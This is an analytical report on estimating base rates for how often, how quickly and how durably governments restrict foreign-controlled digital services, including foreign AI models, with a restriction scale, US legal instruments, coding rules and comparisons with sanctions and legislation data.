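# How often, how fast and how durably states restrict foreign-controlled digital services: base rates for forecasting limits on foreign AI models

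## Background: forecasting government bans from past cases

Governments sometimes restrict a foreign app, network supplier or piece of software because they fear that its owner, or the state whose law binds its owner, could misuse it. Some restrictions only keep a product off officials' phones, while others block it nationwide. Many official warnings never lead to a rule. Forecasting a ban means estimating, before the government decides, how probable the ban is, when it would start and how long it would last.

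Officials in several countries have now voiced this kind of concern about foreign AI models. In July 2026 China's industry ministry warned that Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, could send users' data to a remote server without consent (Constantin, 2026, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*). In September China's minister of state security named two American models as a risk to the country's infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). In November the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that Chinese models were spreading through American business much as Chinese network equipment once had (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

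A company deciding whether to build a product on a foreign model needs to know how likely a ban is, how soon it might come, and whether it would last. A government warning may be the first step towards a ban or the government's whole response, and it is rarely clear from the wording which it is. An obvious source of evidence is what governments did after earlier warnings.

### Reference class, base rate and calibration

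Suppose a communications ministry declares a foreign mapping app a danger to national security, and a forecaster must estimate the probability that the ministry will restrict the app within two years. The forecaster finds 20 earlier warnings about foreign apps. In 6 of these cases, the government followed up within two years with a binding restriction, meaning a legal act that forbids or sets conditions on use, sale or purchase. The 20 warnings are the forecaster's *reference class*, the set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn a frequency from. The *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. Without other information, the forecaster would put the probability of a restriction at 30%.

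Another forecaster might use a narrower class, such as apps from countries with which the government had a military dispute. If 8 of the 20 apps fit that description and the government restricted 4 of them, 50% looks like the better starting point for a mapping app from such a country, but it rests on only 8 cases. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52% for the class of 20 and from about 22% to 78% for the class of 8. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described the same trade-off in *Intuitive Prediction*, using the example of a publisher estimating a book's sales. The class of all hardcover novels provides plenty of data but mixes very different books. Books by the same author are a natural comparison, but the new book may sell in numbers that none of the earlier ones reached. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

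Both intervals assume that the cases are independent, but government bans often are not. ITIF's *Groupthink Is To Blame for Recent TikTok Bans*, an opinion piece from a Washington technology think tank, argues that governments barred the video app TikTok from official devices largely because others had done so. One of its examples is a British member of parliament who wanted Britain to follow suit to avoid looking like a "tech security laggard". The piece does not test this explanation against the obvious alternative, that governments reacted separately to the same evidence. Under either explanation, ten bans in quick succession provide less information than ten unrelated decisions. Copying can also help with forecasting, because a country probably becomes more likely to act once its close allies have.

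A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that events given a 30% chance occur about 30% of the time. No single outcome can test this. If the ministry restricts the mapping app, that doesn't show the 30% forecast was wrong, but if the forecaster gave 30% on fifty such questions and forty of the bans came about, the forecaster was badly calibrated. Good forecasting also requires telling likely bans from unlikely ones. If about 30% of the cases in a class end in a ban, someone who answers "30%" to every question drawn from it will be well calibrated but unable to do this.

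People are poorly calibrated on unfamiliar quantities. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained some true value, such as the population of a country. The true value should fall outside such ranges about 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters were well calibrated when predicting the next day's temperature. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition, since forecasters see similar patterns again and again and learn the outcome within a day. Anyone forecasting bans is in a much worse position, because the decisions are few, the laws differ from country to country, and the outcome may not be known for years. Their first estimate of the range of possible dates is therefore likely to be too narrow.

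### The outside view and the inside view

A forecast can start from facts about the particular case, which Kahneman and Tversky called "singular" information, or from facts about how similar cases turned out, which they called "distributional" information. For the mapping app, the minister's speech, the strength of the evidence and relations with the app's home country are singular, while the 6 restrictions out of 20 are distributional. In earlier studies, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, they found that people rank outcomes by how well each one fits their impression of the case and give little weight to how common it is. An angry parliamentary hearing about espionage fits the idea of a coming ban very well, so people will tend to predict a ban even if many such hearings were not followed by one.

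Reasoning only from the parts of a case also distorts estimates of how long it will take. Kahneman and Tversky's example was a building, which opens on schedule only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be large. Similarly, for a ban to take effect on schedule, an agency has to finish its review, lawyers have to find a legal power, a minister has to sign, officials have to publish the rule, and the courts must not suspend it. If each of the five steps independently has an 85% chance of going to schedule, the chance that all five do is only 44%. Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take, rather than how this one might go wrong.

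Kahneman later gave the two approaches their current names. The *outside view* starts from the frequency in similar cases, and the *inside view* starts from the details of the case at hand. In their book *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, and the journalist Dan Gardner make it a rule to take the outside view first. In their example, quoted in Econlib's *outside first* (2015), a good forecaster asked whether a certain family owns a pet first finds out that about 62% of American households do, and only then considers the family's house, income and children. The order matters because, as Kahneman and Tversky noted, people who adjust a first number usually end up too close to it, so it is safer to start from a real frequency than from a hunch.

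When there is no list of cases to count, a forecaster can also estimate a base rate from elapsed time. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the example of the two Koreas, which had gone about fifty years without fighting. The chance of war in any one decade should therefore not be much above 20%, and the forecaster then adjusts that figure for current events. The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit on the chance that a country will impose a kind of ban it has never imposed before.

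How far should the details move the forecast? Kahneman and Tversky proposed a formula:

forecast = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and the actual outcomes. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, so *r* is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If the editor's impressions were worthless, *r* would be zero and the forecast would be the average. The formula suits quantities, so it applies fairly directly to the number of months before a ban, but for the probability of a ban it is a rule of thumb at best. Kahneman and Tversky also cautioned that nobody had yet evaluated the procedure systematically.

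Tetlock's tournaments provide later evidence for the outside view as one part of a successful method, but they do not isolate its effect. His team, the Good Judgment Project, competed in a forecasting contest run by the US intelligence community and beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Those margins reflect everything the team did. The team also ran a randomised trial of a one-hour training module, but the module taught the outside view alongside probabilistic reasoning and ways to avoid bias.

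When a question has few precedents, a forecaster can often find more by changing the quantity to be predicted. Kahneman and Tversky observed that the costs of two unlike projects are hard to compare, but that the percentages by which they overran their budgets can be compared. They accepted that some problems have no useful precedents, such as predicting in 1977 the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. AI models might seem to present another such problem because, unlike telephone masts, they can be downloaded, retrained and renamed. There are hardly any precedents for whether the United States will ban a particular Chinese model, but a forecaster can draw on many past cases to estimate how often an official warning about a foreign supplier leads to a binding restriction within two years.

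American contracting law gives this broader grouping some support. A Treasury summary of the federal purchasing rules lists the bans on TikTok and on certain Chinese telecoms and video surveillance equipment alongside the general ban on breaching orders under a 2018 supply-chain security law. The Department of Homeland Security used that law in 2026 to exclude products of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Officials therefore already treat network equipment, an app and an AI model as comparable in government purchasing. The comparison is weaker for private use, where how a model reaches its users matters more.

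### Hosted services and open-weight models

A *hosted service* runs on the provider's servers. The user types a question into an app or website, which sends it to the provider and displays the answer. The provider can read and store the text, change the model overnight or cut the user off. To stop the service, a government can order app stores to remove it and internet companies to block its address.

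The developer of an *open-weight model*, by contrast, publishes the model's weights for download (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that make up most of a trained AI model and determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with suitable machines can then run the model, alter it and build it into other products without further contact with the developer.

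A company can use a Chinese model without doing business with its developer. According to the House report, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, on infrastructure in the United States. One use is an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that European Union agencies have also tested such models on their own secure infrastructure.

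The security concerns about DeepSeek depend on whether people use its own app or a downloaded copy of its model. Part of the American case against DeepSeek was that its servers are in China, where the authorities could gain access to sensitive data, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). That is a reason to avoid the app, but it applies much less to a copy of the model on an American server, because a file of weights does not send data anywhere by itself. Other concerns still apply to downloaded copies. The chairmen of the two House committees argue that each adapted copy carries the original model's training and behaviour into new products without disclosing its origin.

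A ban on a model that firms can copy is also harder to enforce than a ban on network equipment, which is bulky enough for inspectors to find. Once thousands of firms have copied a model, a government cannot recall it. It can only forbid firms to use or buy the model and try to detect violations. The effect on a forecast is unclear, because this difficulty may deter a government from imposing a general ban or persuade it to act early, before the copies spread.

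### Five suppliers and the problem of famous cases

Five names come up constantly in arguments about foreign technology. Huawei, a Chinese company that describes itself as owned by its employees, sells phones and telecoms network equipment, which officials feared Beijing could use to spy on networks or disable them. Kaspersky, a Moscow company led by its founder Eugene Kaspersky, sells antivirus software. The software needs deep access to the computers it protects, which raised fears that Russian intelligence could exploit that access. TikTok is a short-video app the Chinese company ByteDance built and long controlled, and officials worried that the Chinese state could obtain its users' data or influence what they watch. DJI, a private company from Shenzhen, makes cheap camera drones that police forces, farmers and power companies fly, and critics feared that images of sensitive sites would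 reach the Chinese authorities. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded by the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng, offers a hosted chatbot and open-weight models, and governments worried about the data their staff might type into the chatbot.

At least one government has placed a binding restriction on each of the five, which is a large part of why they are famous. A forecaster who counted only these suppliers would get a base rate of 100%. The House chairmen's argument about AI models has this weakness because it relies on Huawei and DJI, where they say the warning came early and the response far too late. Two cases that ended in restrictions can show that delay is harmful, but to estimate how often a warning leads to a restriction, a forecaster must also count the suppliers that officials warned about and did not restrict.

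### Three quantities to estimate

Forecasting restrictions from past cases requires three numbers: the share of official concerns that led to binding restrictions, the time between concern and restriction, and the share of restrictions that governments or courts later reversed. All three depend on how the forecaster defines a case.

The share of past cases that ended in a restriction depends on what counts as one. Constantin's article opens with China telling companies to drop Claude Code, but the alert itself covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and told users to uninstall them or upgrade. One researcher might record this as a ban on an American AI product, and another as a notice about a security flaw. The American order against DeepSeek binds federal civilian agencies but leaves private firms and individuals free to use the company's products. It counts as a restriction if the question includes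 limits on government purchasing, but not if the question is about nationwide bans.

The waiting time depends on which dates are used for its start and end. The DeepSeek order dates from late July 2026, according to ABC News, but the department did not make it public until 19 October, a difference of nearly three months. The calculation should also include warnings that have not yet led to a restriction, because counting only completed cases makes governments look faster than they are.

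Reversals are even harder to count. ITIF noted that by early 2023 Pakistan had lifted and reimposed its nationwide TikTok ban several times. This could count as one restriction or several short ones, depending on whether a researcher counts countries or orders, and that choice changes the share of bans reported as reversed. The share also depends on the age of the bans, since a government that blocked an app last month has had little time to reverse the decision.

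## Defining a restriction: from official warning to nationwide ban

News reports use "ban" both for a rule that keeps TikTok off ministers' phones and for an order that blocks it for every user in a country. A forecaster who counts the two together cannot tell how likely either one is. It is better to classify measures by who must obey them and what a private user can still do, which gives seven levels.

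### Seven levels of restriction

| Level | Who must obey | What a private user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Official warning | Nobody | Everything |
| 2. Device ban | Officials on government phones and computers, sometimes anyone on government networks | Use the product freely on their own devices and connections |
| 3. Procurement exclusion | Government buyers, often their contractors too | Buy and use the product, except in work on government contracts |
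| 4. Removal from app stores, or suspension of new downloads | App stores or the provider | Keep using an installed copy, usually without updates |
| 5. Bar on new equipment or sales | Sellers, importers or network operators | Keep what they already own, often without support |
| 6. Forced divestiture | The foreign owner | Carry on as before if the owner sells, but perhaps lose the service if not |
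| 7. Nationwide block | Internet providers, often app stores too | Reach the service only by getting round the block, which may be illegal |

An official warning is not a binding restriction, even if most officials follow it. In November 2022 a Dutch ministry advised government staff to suspend their use of TikTok, and an order to remove it from official phones followed in March 2023. The device ban began with the order, and dating it from the advice would make the Dutch government look four months faster than it was.

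Some device bans also affect people who do not work for the government. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) quotes an American state's order that covers agency staff, contractors on state-owned equipment, and anyone using the state's wireless networks. A visitor to a state office would break this rule by opening DeepSeek on their phone over the office Wi-Fi, but not over a mobile connection.

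Levels 4 and 7 are easy to confuse because both can make an app disappear from the stores. In April 2019 Google and Apple removed TikTok from their Indian app stores after a court order, but people who already had it could keep using it. A nationwide block interferes with the connection itself. In March 2025 Albania's authorities told internet providers to block TikTok's numeric internet addresses, lookups that turn its name into such an address, and connections that carry its name. Users can often get round such a block with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through a computer abroad.

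The levels run roughly from narrow to wide, but a government can skip some of them. A higher level does not always cost more. For example, replacing a supplier's equipment throughout a country's phone networks may cost far more than blocking an app.

### US rules for the government's own systems

A government can impose only the levels of restriction it has the legal power to impose, so a forecaster needs to know which legal instrument an agency would use. The quickest instrument for restricting software on US federal agencies' computers is a binding operational directive, which the statute defines as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information systems from a threat. The Department of Homeland Security (2017) quoted this definition when it published its directive against Kaspersky.

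The directive's timetable, reproduced in *BOD 17-01* by CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal. Agencies had to start removing the products after 90 days. The directive did not apply to national security systems or to some military and intelligence systems. It also left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Such a gap would matter a great deal for an AI model, since firms often build models into their own products. The 2026 order against DeepSeek does cover third-party products developed with DeepSeek's technology, The Korea Times reported.

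That order came under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the president signed on 21 December 2018. The Act set up a council of officials from several departments, chaired by the White House budget office, to replace case-by-case responses to risky suppliers. In its final rule, the Federal Acquisition Security Council (2021) laid down the following procedure:

1. A council member or the head of an agency refers a supplier or product to the council. The council can also act on information from a private company if it finds the information credible.
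2. The council weighs factors such as the product's access to data and the supplier's ties to a foreign government. Foreign ownership alone is not enough for an order.
3. If the council recommends an order, it must explain why milder measures would not do. The supplier has 30 days to reply, and the council may withdraw the recommendation.
4. Three officials decide separately whether to issue an order. The secretary of homeland security decides for civilian agencies, the secretary of defense for the military and most national security systems, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence agencies and certain highly classified systems.

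An exclusion order stops agencies from buying the product, and a removal order makes them remove it from systems they already run. Both can bind contractors, but neither applies to a private firm's other business. An agency may ask for an exemption if it has a compelling reason. The officials must review every order at least once a year and may narrow or cancel it, but not widen it. A supplier can appeal to a federal court within 60 days.

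The government keeps a recommendation confidential if the council withdraws it or all three officials decline to act on it. Outside forecasters can therefore count the orders that become public, but they cannot calculate what share of recommendations lead to an order.

### US rules that reach private users

The Commerce Department can go beyond government purchasing. A 2019 executive order lets it investigate transactions in foreign-linked information technology and prohibit them or set conditions. It first used this power to prohibit a supplier's products in June 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). Kaspersky had to stop selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from 29 September 2024, stop updating copies already in use. Existing customers could keep the software without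 legal penalty, but antivirus software soon loses most of its value without updates. The bureau also barred other companies from reselling the software or building it into their own products. This was a level 5 restriction, and the same power could in principle stop an American firm from selling a product built on a foreign AI model.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that it considers a security threat. Telecoms companies may not spend certain federal subsidies on listed products, and the FCC refuses to authorise new models of listed equipment, which generally keeps them off the American market. Owners can keep using equipment they already have. Listing affects software much less because software needs no equipment authorisation of its own. The FCC listed Kaspersky's security products in March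 2022, but only the Commerce Department's decision two years later ended their sale to the public.

One legal restriction can trigger another. The FCC must list communications products that the supply-chain council has specifically determined to be a threat. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025), a law firm's briefing, argues that a council recommendation probably counts as such a determination. Forecasters should therefore not treat an order and a later FCC listing as independent events.

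Governments usually force divestiture through foreign-investment review. In the United States, a Treasury-led committee examines foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block or undo any that threaten national security. President Trump used this power in 2020 to order ByteDance to sell the assets behind TikTok's American business. The power depends on a foreign investment in an American business, so it would not apply to a Chinese laboratory that developed its own model and merely offered it to Americans online.

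Congress can create any of the seven levels by statute. It banned federal use of Kaspersky products in the defence budget law for 2018, and in 2024 it passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok. State legislatures can pass restrictions too. Montana passed a law in May 2023 that would have stopped app stores from offering TikTok in the state, but a federal judge blocked it before it took effect.

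### Why the Entity List is not a ban on use

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, but it does not stop Americans from buying from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) say that American companies can still deal with a listed organisation, though they advise caution. Other guidance from the bureau states that a listing "does not create a prohibition on purchases".

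In January 2025 the department listed the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and several related companies in a Federal Register rule (2025). American firms then needed a licence to send Zhipu advanced chips but could still use its models. According to the rule, officials add an organisation to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Listings may therefore last longer than other measures, and counting them as bans would overstate how often governments restrict use and how long the restrictions last.

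In June 2024 the Commerce Department took two separate actions against Kaspersky. It prohibited the company's American sales under its supply-chain power, and it put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities. A note on CISA's page about the 2017 directive wrongly attributes the end of those sales to the Entity List.

### Instruments in other countries

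In the European Union, a national data-protection authority can order a company to stop processing personal data, temporarily or for good. The order binds the company, which may respond by withdrawing its app from local stores, so the usual result is level 4. The same kind of law can lead to a much wider restriction, as in Uzbekistan, which put TikTok on a register of companies that had broken its personal data law in July 2021, and people in the country could no longer reach the app. Because the type of law does not determine the level, a researcher has to record what each data-protection order did.

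Telecom-security laws usually produce level 5 restrictions. Under a 2021 British law, a minister can name a supplier as a security risk and direct network operators to stop installing its equipment or remove it. The direction does not apply to the public, so a British shopper can still buy a Huawei phone.

Blocking orders produce level 7 restrictions. India's information technology law lets the central government order companies to block public access to online material on grounds such as national security. India used this power in June 2020 to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese troops. A government with this power can act within days because it doesn't need to pass a new law or conduct a long investigation of the company.

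### The Acronis order

A government may not use a power until years after gaining it. The first public order under the 2018 supply-chain Act came in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells cybersecurity and data-protection software. The director of national intelligence excluded Acronis from purchases by intelligence agencies and told them to remove its products. The official entry, reproduced in Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025), gives no end date or reasons.

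The order took effect on 11 July 2025, more than six and a half years after the president signed the Act, and the government published it on 15 September. Officials spent much of the interval preparing the procedure, although Mayer Brown called it "a prolonged period of inactivity". The council issued an interim rule in September 2020 and a final rule in August 2021. The contract clauses that tell suppliers how to comply did not follow until late 2023.

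This delay would have misled anyone who estimated the chance of an order from elapsed time. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened. It adds two imaginary years to the record, one with an order and one without. In early July 2025 the Act had gone six full years without a public order, so the rule gives a chance of 1/(6 + 2), or about 12%, for the next year. Counting only from the contract clauses leaves one full year, which raises the estimate to 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Both figures are crude, but the later starting point is more sensible because the system was fully in place by then. The government issued the Acronis order later in July 2025 and the DeepSeek order about a year after that.

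The order also spread beyond the agencies it named. Although it did not appear to be government-wide, the General Services Administration applied it to the shared purchasing contracts it runs for many agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. The agency also removed Acronis products from its online store, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Contractors who find that they have used a banned product must report it within three business days. But the contract rules do not define "use", and the National Law Review complained that contractors could only speculate about what they had to report.

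### Hard cases

Some governments ban a service and then let people use it. The US government did not enforce its TikTok ban after the law took effect in January 2025. Albania's TikTok ban was still officially in force in June 2025, when many people were using the app without a virtual private network. A researcher studying government decisions should count both as bans, but one studying whether users lost access should not. The cleanest solution is to record the ban's adoption as a restriction and lasting non-enforcement as a reversal.

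A general rule should count as a restriction on a foreign provider only where the government names that provider as a target. In March 2023, France barred "recreational" apps from government employees' work phones, including TikTok, Twitter, Instagram, Netflix and the game Candy Crush. In practice this was a device ban on TikTok. But if a general rule counts as a restriction on every foreign app it covers, France also restricted Netflix, and that case doesn't help estimate how often fears of foreign control lead to bans.

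In November 2024, Canada ordered TikTok to close its Canadian business but let people keep using the app. The order was binding and serious for the company, but it fits none of the seven levels and belongs in a separate category of orders against a company's local business.

Users in Hong Kong lost TikTok without a ban. ByteDance withdrew the app in July 2020, about a week after China's new national security law for the city took effect. A withdrawal disrupts a business that depends on a foreign service as much as a block does, so the business should plan for that risk too. The Hong Kong case should not count toward the base rate for government restrictions, because no authority had ordered the withdrawal.

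A measure counts as a restriction here only if the supplier is foreign to the state imposing it. In 2026 the US Defense Department used the supply-chain Act to bar products made by Anthropic, an American company, from some military contracts, and a federal appeals court refused to suspend the measure while the case continued, as JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* reports. This measure does not count because Anthropic is American, but a Chinese order against the company would.

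### Coding rules

Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, shows how to keep these distinctions apart. Its entry on the Zhipu listing, *BIS amendment to the Entity List in the Export Administration Regulations*, has separate fields for the type of instrument, its status, its date and the level of government, and classifies the measure as an export licensing requirement. A count of restrictions on foreign services needs similar fields, and rules for filling them in:

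1. Treat each pair of a national government and a provider as one case, and record regional governments separately. If a government lifts a ban and later reimposes it, the pair is still one case, but each ban has its own duration.
2. Count a provider as foreign if, on the date of the measure, it or its controlling owner answers to the law of another state.
3. Require a legal act that forbids or sets conditions on use, sale or purchase. The act may come from a legislature, court, minister or regulator. Advice, unpassed bills and export controls do not count.
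4. Require the act, or the official announcement of it, to name the provider. Record other measures as general rules and leave them out of the base rate.
5. Record every level the government reaches, each with its own date, and note whether a device ban or procurement exclusion covers the whole government or only part of it.
6. Date a measure from the first official publication or announcement, and keep the legal effective date in a second column.
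7. Record a reversal if the government withdraws or suspends the measure, if a court blocks it, or if for 180 days in a row no authority enforces it and ordinary users can still do what it forbids.
8. Record orders against a company's local business, and withdrawals that no authority ordered, in separate categories outside the base rate.

The sixth rule uses the publication date because forecasters can settle a question only with public information. This choice affects the DeepSeek order and a TikTok ban that the Philippine armed forces disclosed in February 2024, when it had already applied "for a long time". The 180-day limit in the seventh rule is a judgement. A shorter limit would count brief delays in enforcement as reversals, and a longer one would leave more of the recent cases undecided.

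Two people should classify a sample of cases separately before anyone relies on the count. If most answers are "no", raw agreement can make the rules look more reliable than they are. If two researchers each answer "yes" in 20 of 100 cases and agree on 90, chance alone would produce agreement on about 68, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is then (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The researchers can use the ten disagreements to find which rules need rewriting.

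The Acronis order shows how much depends on the rules. Suppose the question is whether the United States had restricted Acronis by a certain date:

| What counts as a restriction | By 31 August 2025 | By 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any binding order, dated from when it took effect | Yes | Yes |
| Any binding order, dated from publication | No | Yes |
| An order that itself covers the whole federal government | No | No |
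| A limit on private use outside government contracts | No | No |

Under the eight rules above, Acronis counts as a "yes" from 15 September 2025, as a level 3 restriction covering part of the government. The official entry gives that date as the order's creation date, but two law firms, Crowell & Moring and Morgan Lewis, say the order was released on 18 September.

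## Defining an announced concern, and counting those that came to nothing

The eight coding rules define when a restriction exists, but a base rate also needs a rule for when a concern exists. Each concern that qualifies adds one to the denominator, so a looser rule tends to produce a lower rate.

An announced concern is a public, dated statement by an official body that a named foreign provider poses a risk. Governments and politicians express worries about providers in at least seven ways, some of which commit a government far more than others.

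### Seven kinds of concern

| Kind of concern | What the government has committed | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator's letter | Nothing | An agency has to take up the request |
| Bill | Nothing until a committee or chamber acts on it | The legislature has to pass it |
| Leaked plan | Nothing in public | Officials have to announce the plan and adopt it |
| Agency warning | Its public judgement that the product is risky | A body with the legal power has to act |
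| Minister's threat | The minister's reputation | Lawyers have to find a power and officials have to draft an order |
| Formal investigation | Staff time and, usually, a decision at the end | Investigators have to find a risk and choose a remedy |
| Proposed rule | A draft text and a legal basis | The agency has to consult and issue the final rule |

A case should start only with a statement by an official body, such as a letter that a committee publishes. A letter from a single legislator, a bill that no committee has considered and a leaked plan do not qualify. Researchers should still record these weaker signals and their dates, because a forecaster often has no other evidence.

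Leaks are especially hard to classify because the plan behind one may be well advanced. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that the US Commerce Department had proposed barring sales of products from TP-Link, a router maker with Chinese origins. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Security Boulevard's *After TikTok* (2026). No official had to defend the proposal in public, and the department could drop it without announcing anything.

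An invented example shows how much the choice of signals matters. A researcher picks a date, lists 200 foreign providers that had worried someone in government by then, and records the strongest signal about each. Two years later, the researcher checks which providers face a binding restriction.

| Signals admitted | Providers | Restricted within two years | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules only | 10 | 8 | 80% |
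| Also agency warnings, ministers' threats and formal investigations | 50 | 24 | 48% |
| Also letters, bills and leaks | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The widest class contains five times as many restrictions as the narrowest, but it includes 160 concerns that led to nothing within two years. A forecaster who has seen a proposed rule should start from 80%, and one who has seen only a letter should start from about 11%, the rate among providers that had faced nothing stronger than a letter, bill or leak (16 out of 150).

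The researcher has to record the signals as they stood on the chosen date. If a letter later led to a proposed rule and the researcher moved that provider into the "proposed rule" group, the remaining letters would be mostly those that came to nothing, and the rate for letters would be too low.

### Selection on the outcome

The easiest way to collect cases is to start from a list of bans and look up the warning that came before each one. Statisticians call this *selection on the outcome*, because a case's outcome determines whether it is counted. The five famous suppliers are an extreme example, since they give a base rate of 100%.

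In the invented example, 40 of the 200 providers ended up restricted. A researcher working from lists of bans would find all 40, and might also remember 10 of the 160 unrestricted providers because their controversies were famous. The apparent base rate would be 40 out of 50, or 80%, when the true rate is 20%.

The size of the error depends on how much easier it is to find the bans:

apparent odds = true odds × (share of restricted cases found ÷ share of unrestricted cases found)

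The true odds of restriction here are 40 to 160, or 1 to 4. The researcher found every restricted case but only one in 16 of the others, so the odds appear to be 4 to 1, which is 16 times too high. If a researcher searches a few months of official notices and estimates that a list includes about one in 16 of the warnings that came to nothing, dividing the apparent odds by 16 gives a rough correction.

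Famous cases can also bias a count downwards. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005*, recall that early research on sanctions mostly examined single prominent cases. These were prominent because the sanctions had gone on for a long time without success, so scholars concluded that sanctions do not work.

The remedy is to collect the concerns first and look up the outcomes afterwards. Parliamentary records, agency advisories and news archives are suitable sources because they date from before anyone knew the outcome.

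### How often governments carry out sanctions threats

Political scientists have built such a count for economic sanctions, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset. It covers 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions against another. Morgan and his colleagues searched news archives for words such as "embargo" and "import ban" and summarized each case that seemed to qualify. Coders then filled in the variables from the summaries.

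Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of the cases, or 60%, and only threatened them in the other 567. Some of the 845 sanctions came without any recorded threat, so 60% is not the share of threats that governments carried out. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) provides a better figure for that share. Sanctions followed 285, or 46%, of the 625 threats for which TIES had the information the study needed.

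Another dataset, EUSANCT, covers threats and sanctions by the European Union, the United States and the United Nations from 1989 to 2015. *The Imposition and Effectiveness of Sanctions* (Weber, 2019) reports that sanctions followed 148 of 264 threats, or 56%. The other 61 of the dataset's 209 sanctions, or 29%, came without a threat. If technology bans follow a similar pattern, a forecaster who watches only for warnings will miss many of them.

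The gap between 46% and 56% may come partly from how the two datasets treat weak signals. TIES counts a threat from an individual legislator. EUSANCT counts a threat from the US legislature only if a committee or chamber formally considers a resolution (codebook, Weber and Schneider (2020), *EUSANCT Dataset*). Leaving out weak signals should raise the rate, as it did in the invented example. But EUSANCT also covers fewer governments and a different period, and it excludes purely economic disputes, while trade-only disputes make up 48% of TIES. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to the rule on legislators.

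Both datasets treat a threat as ended if nobody repeats it within a year. In Morgan and colleagues' example, a government threatens sanctions in April 2001, then says nothing more until it makes another threat in May 2002, which they record as a new case. If sanctions followed the second threat, TIES would show two threats, one of them carried out, while a researcher who counted disputes would record a single dispute that ended in sanctions.

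The cases are not independent either. The United States threatened many countries that had joined the International Criminal Court to make them exempt Americans from prosecution. That one campaign produced 71 of the 186 non-trade cases between 2000 and 2005.

Some of the judgements were also hard to reproduce. When coders rated on a ten-point scale how far each side had achieved its goals, one might give the two sides 8 and 6 where another gave them 4 and 3, though they usually agreed on which side had done better. A count of technology bans should therefore ask coders for simple judgements, such as whether an order names the provider, and avoid scores for how serious a concern was.

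Sanctions threats are only a rough analogue for warnings about technology suppliers. They target states, and TIES includes only measures that come with a demand, so it would omit a security ban without one. Officials who warn about a Chinese app often demand nothing, because they are worried about Chinese law, which the app's owner can't change. The two rates make it implausible that nearly every official threat leads to action, but they are poor starting probabilities for any particular supplier.

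### How often bills become law

Most bills in the US Congress fail. Members of the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, introduced 19,315 measures, according to LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*. The National Archives' official list, *118th Congress*, ends at law number 274, so about 1.4% of the measures became law.

Other ways of counting give higher rates. Rogers (2025), writing for a company that tracks legislation, found a rate of 3.3% for the same Congress by including ceremonial measures, such as one designating July as National Blueberry Month. An older analysis by POPVOX (2011) put the rate since 1999 at about 5% by excluding resolutions, because they rarely become law.

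A bill becomes a much stronger signal once a chamber has passed it. The number of bills the House of Representatives passed was about 11% of the number introduced there in 2013–14 and 13.5% in 2015–16, according to Brookings (2017). Bills most often fail because they never pass the chamber where they were introduced, and a forecaster can rule that out once the House has passed a bill against a foreign supplier.

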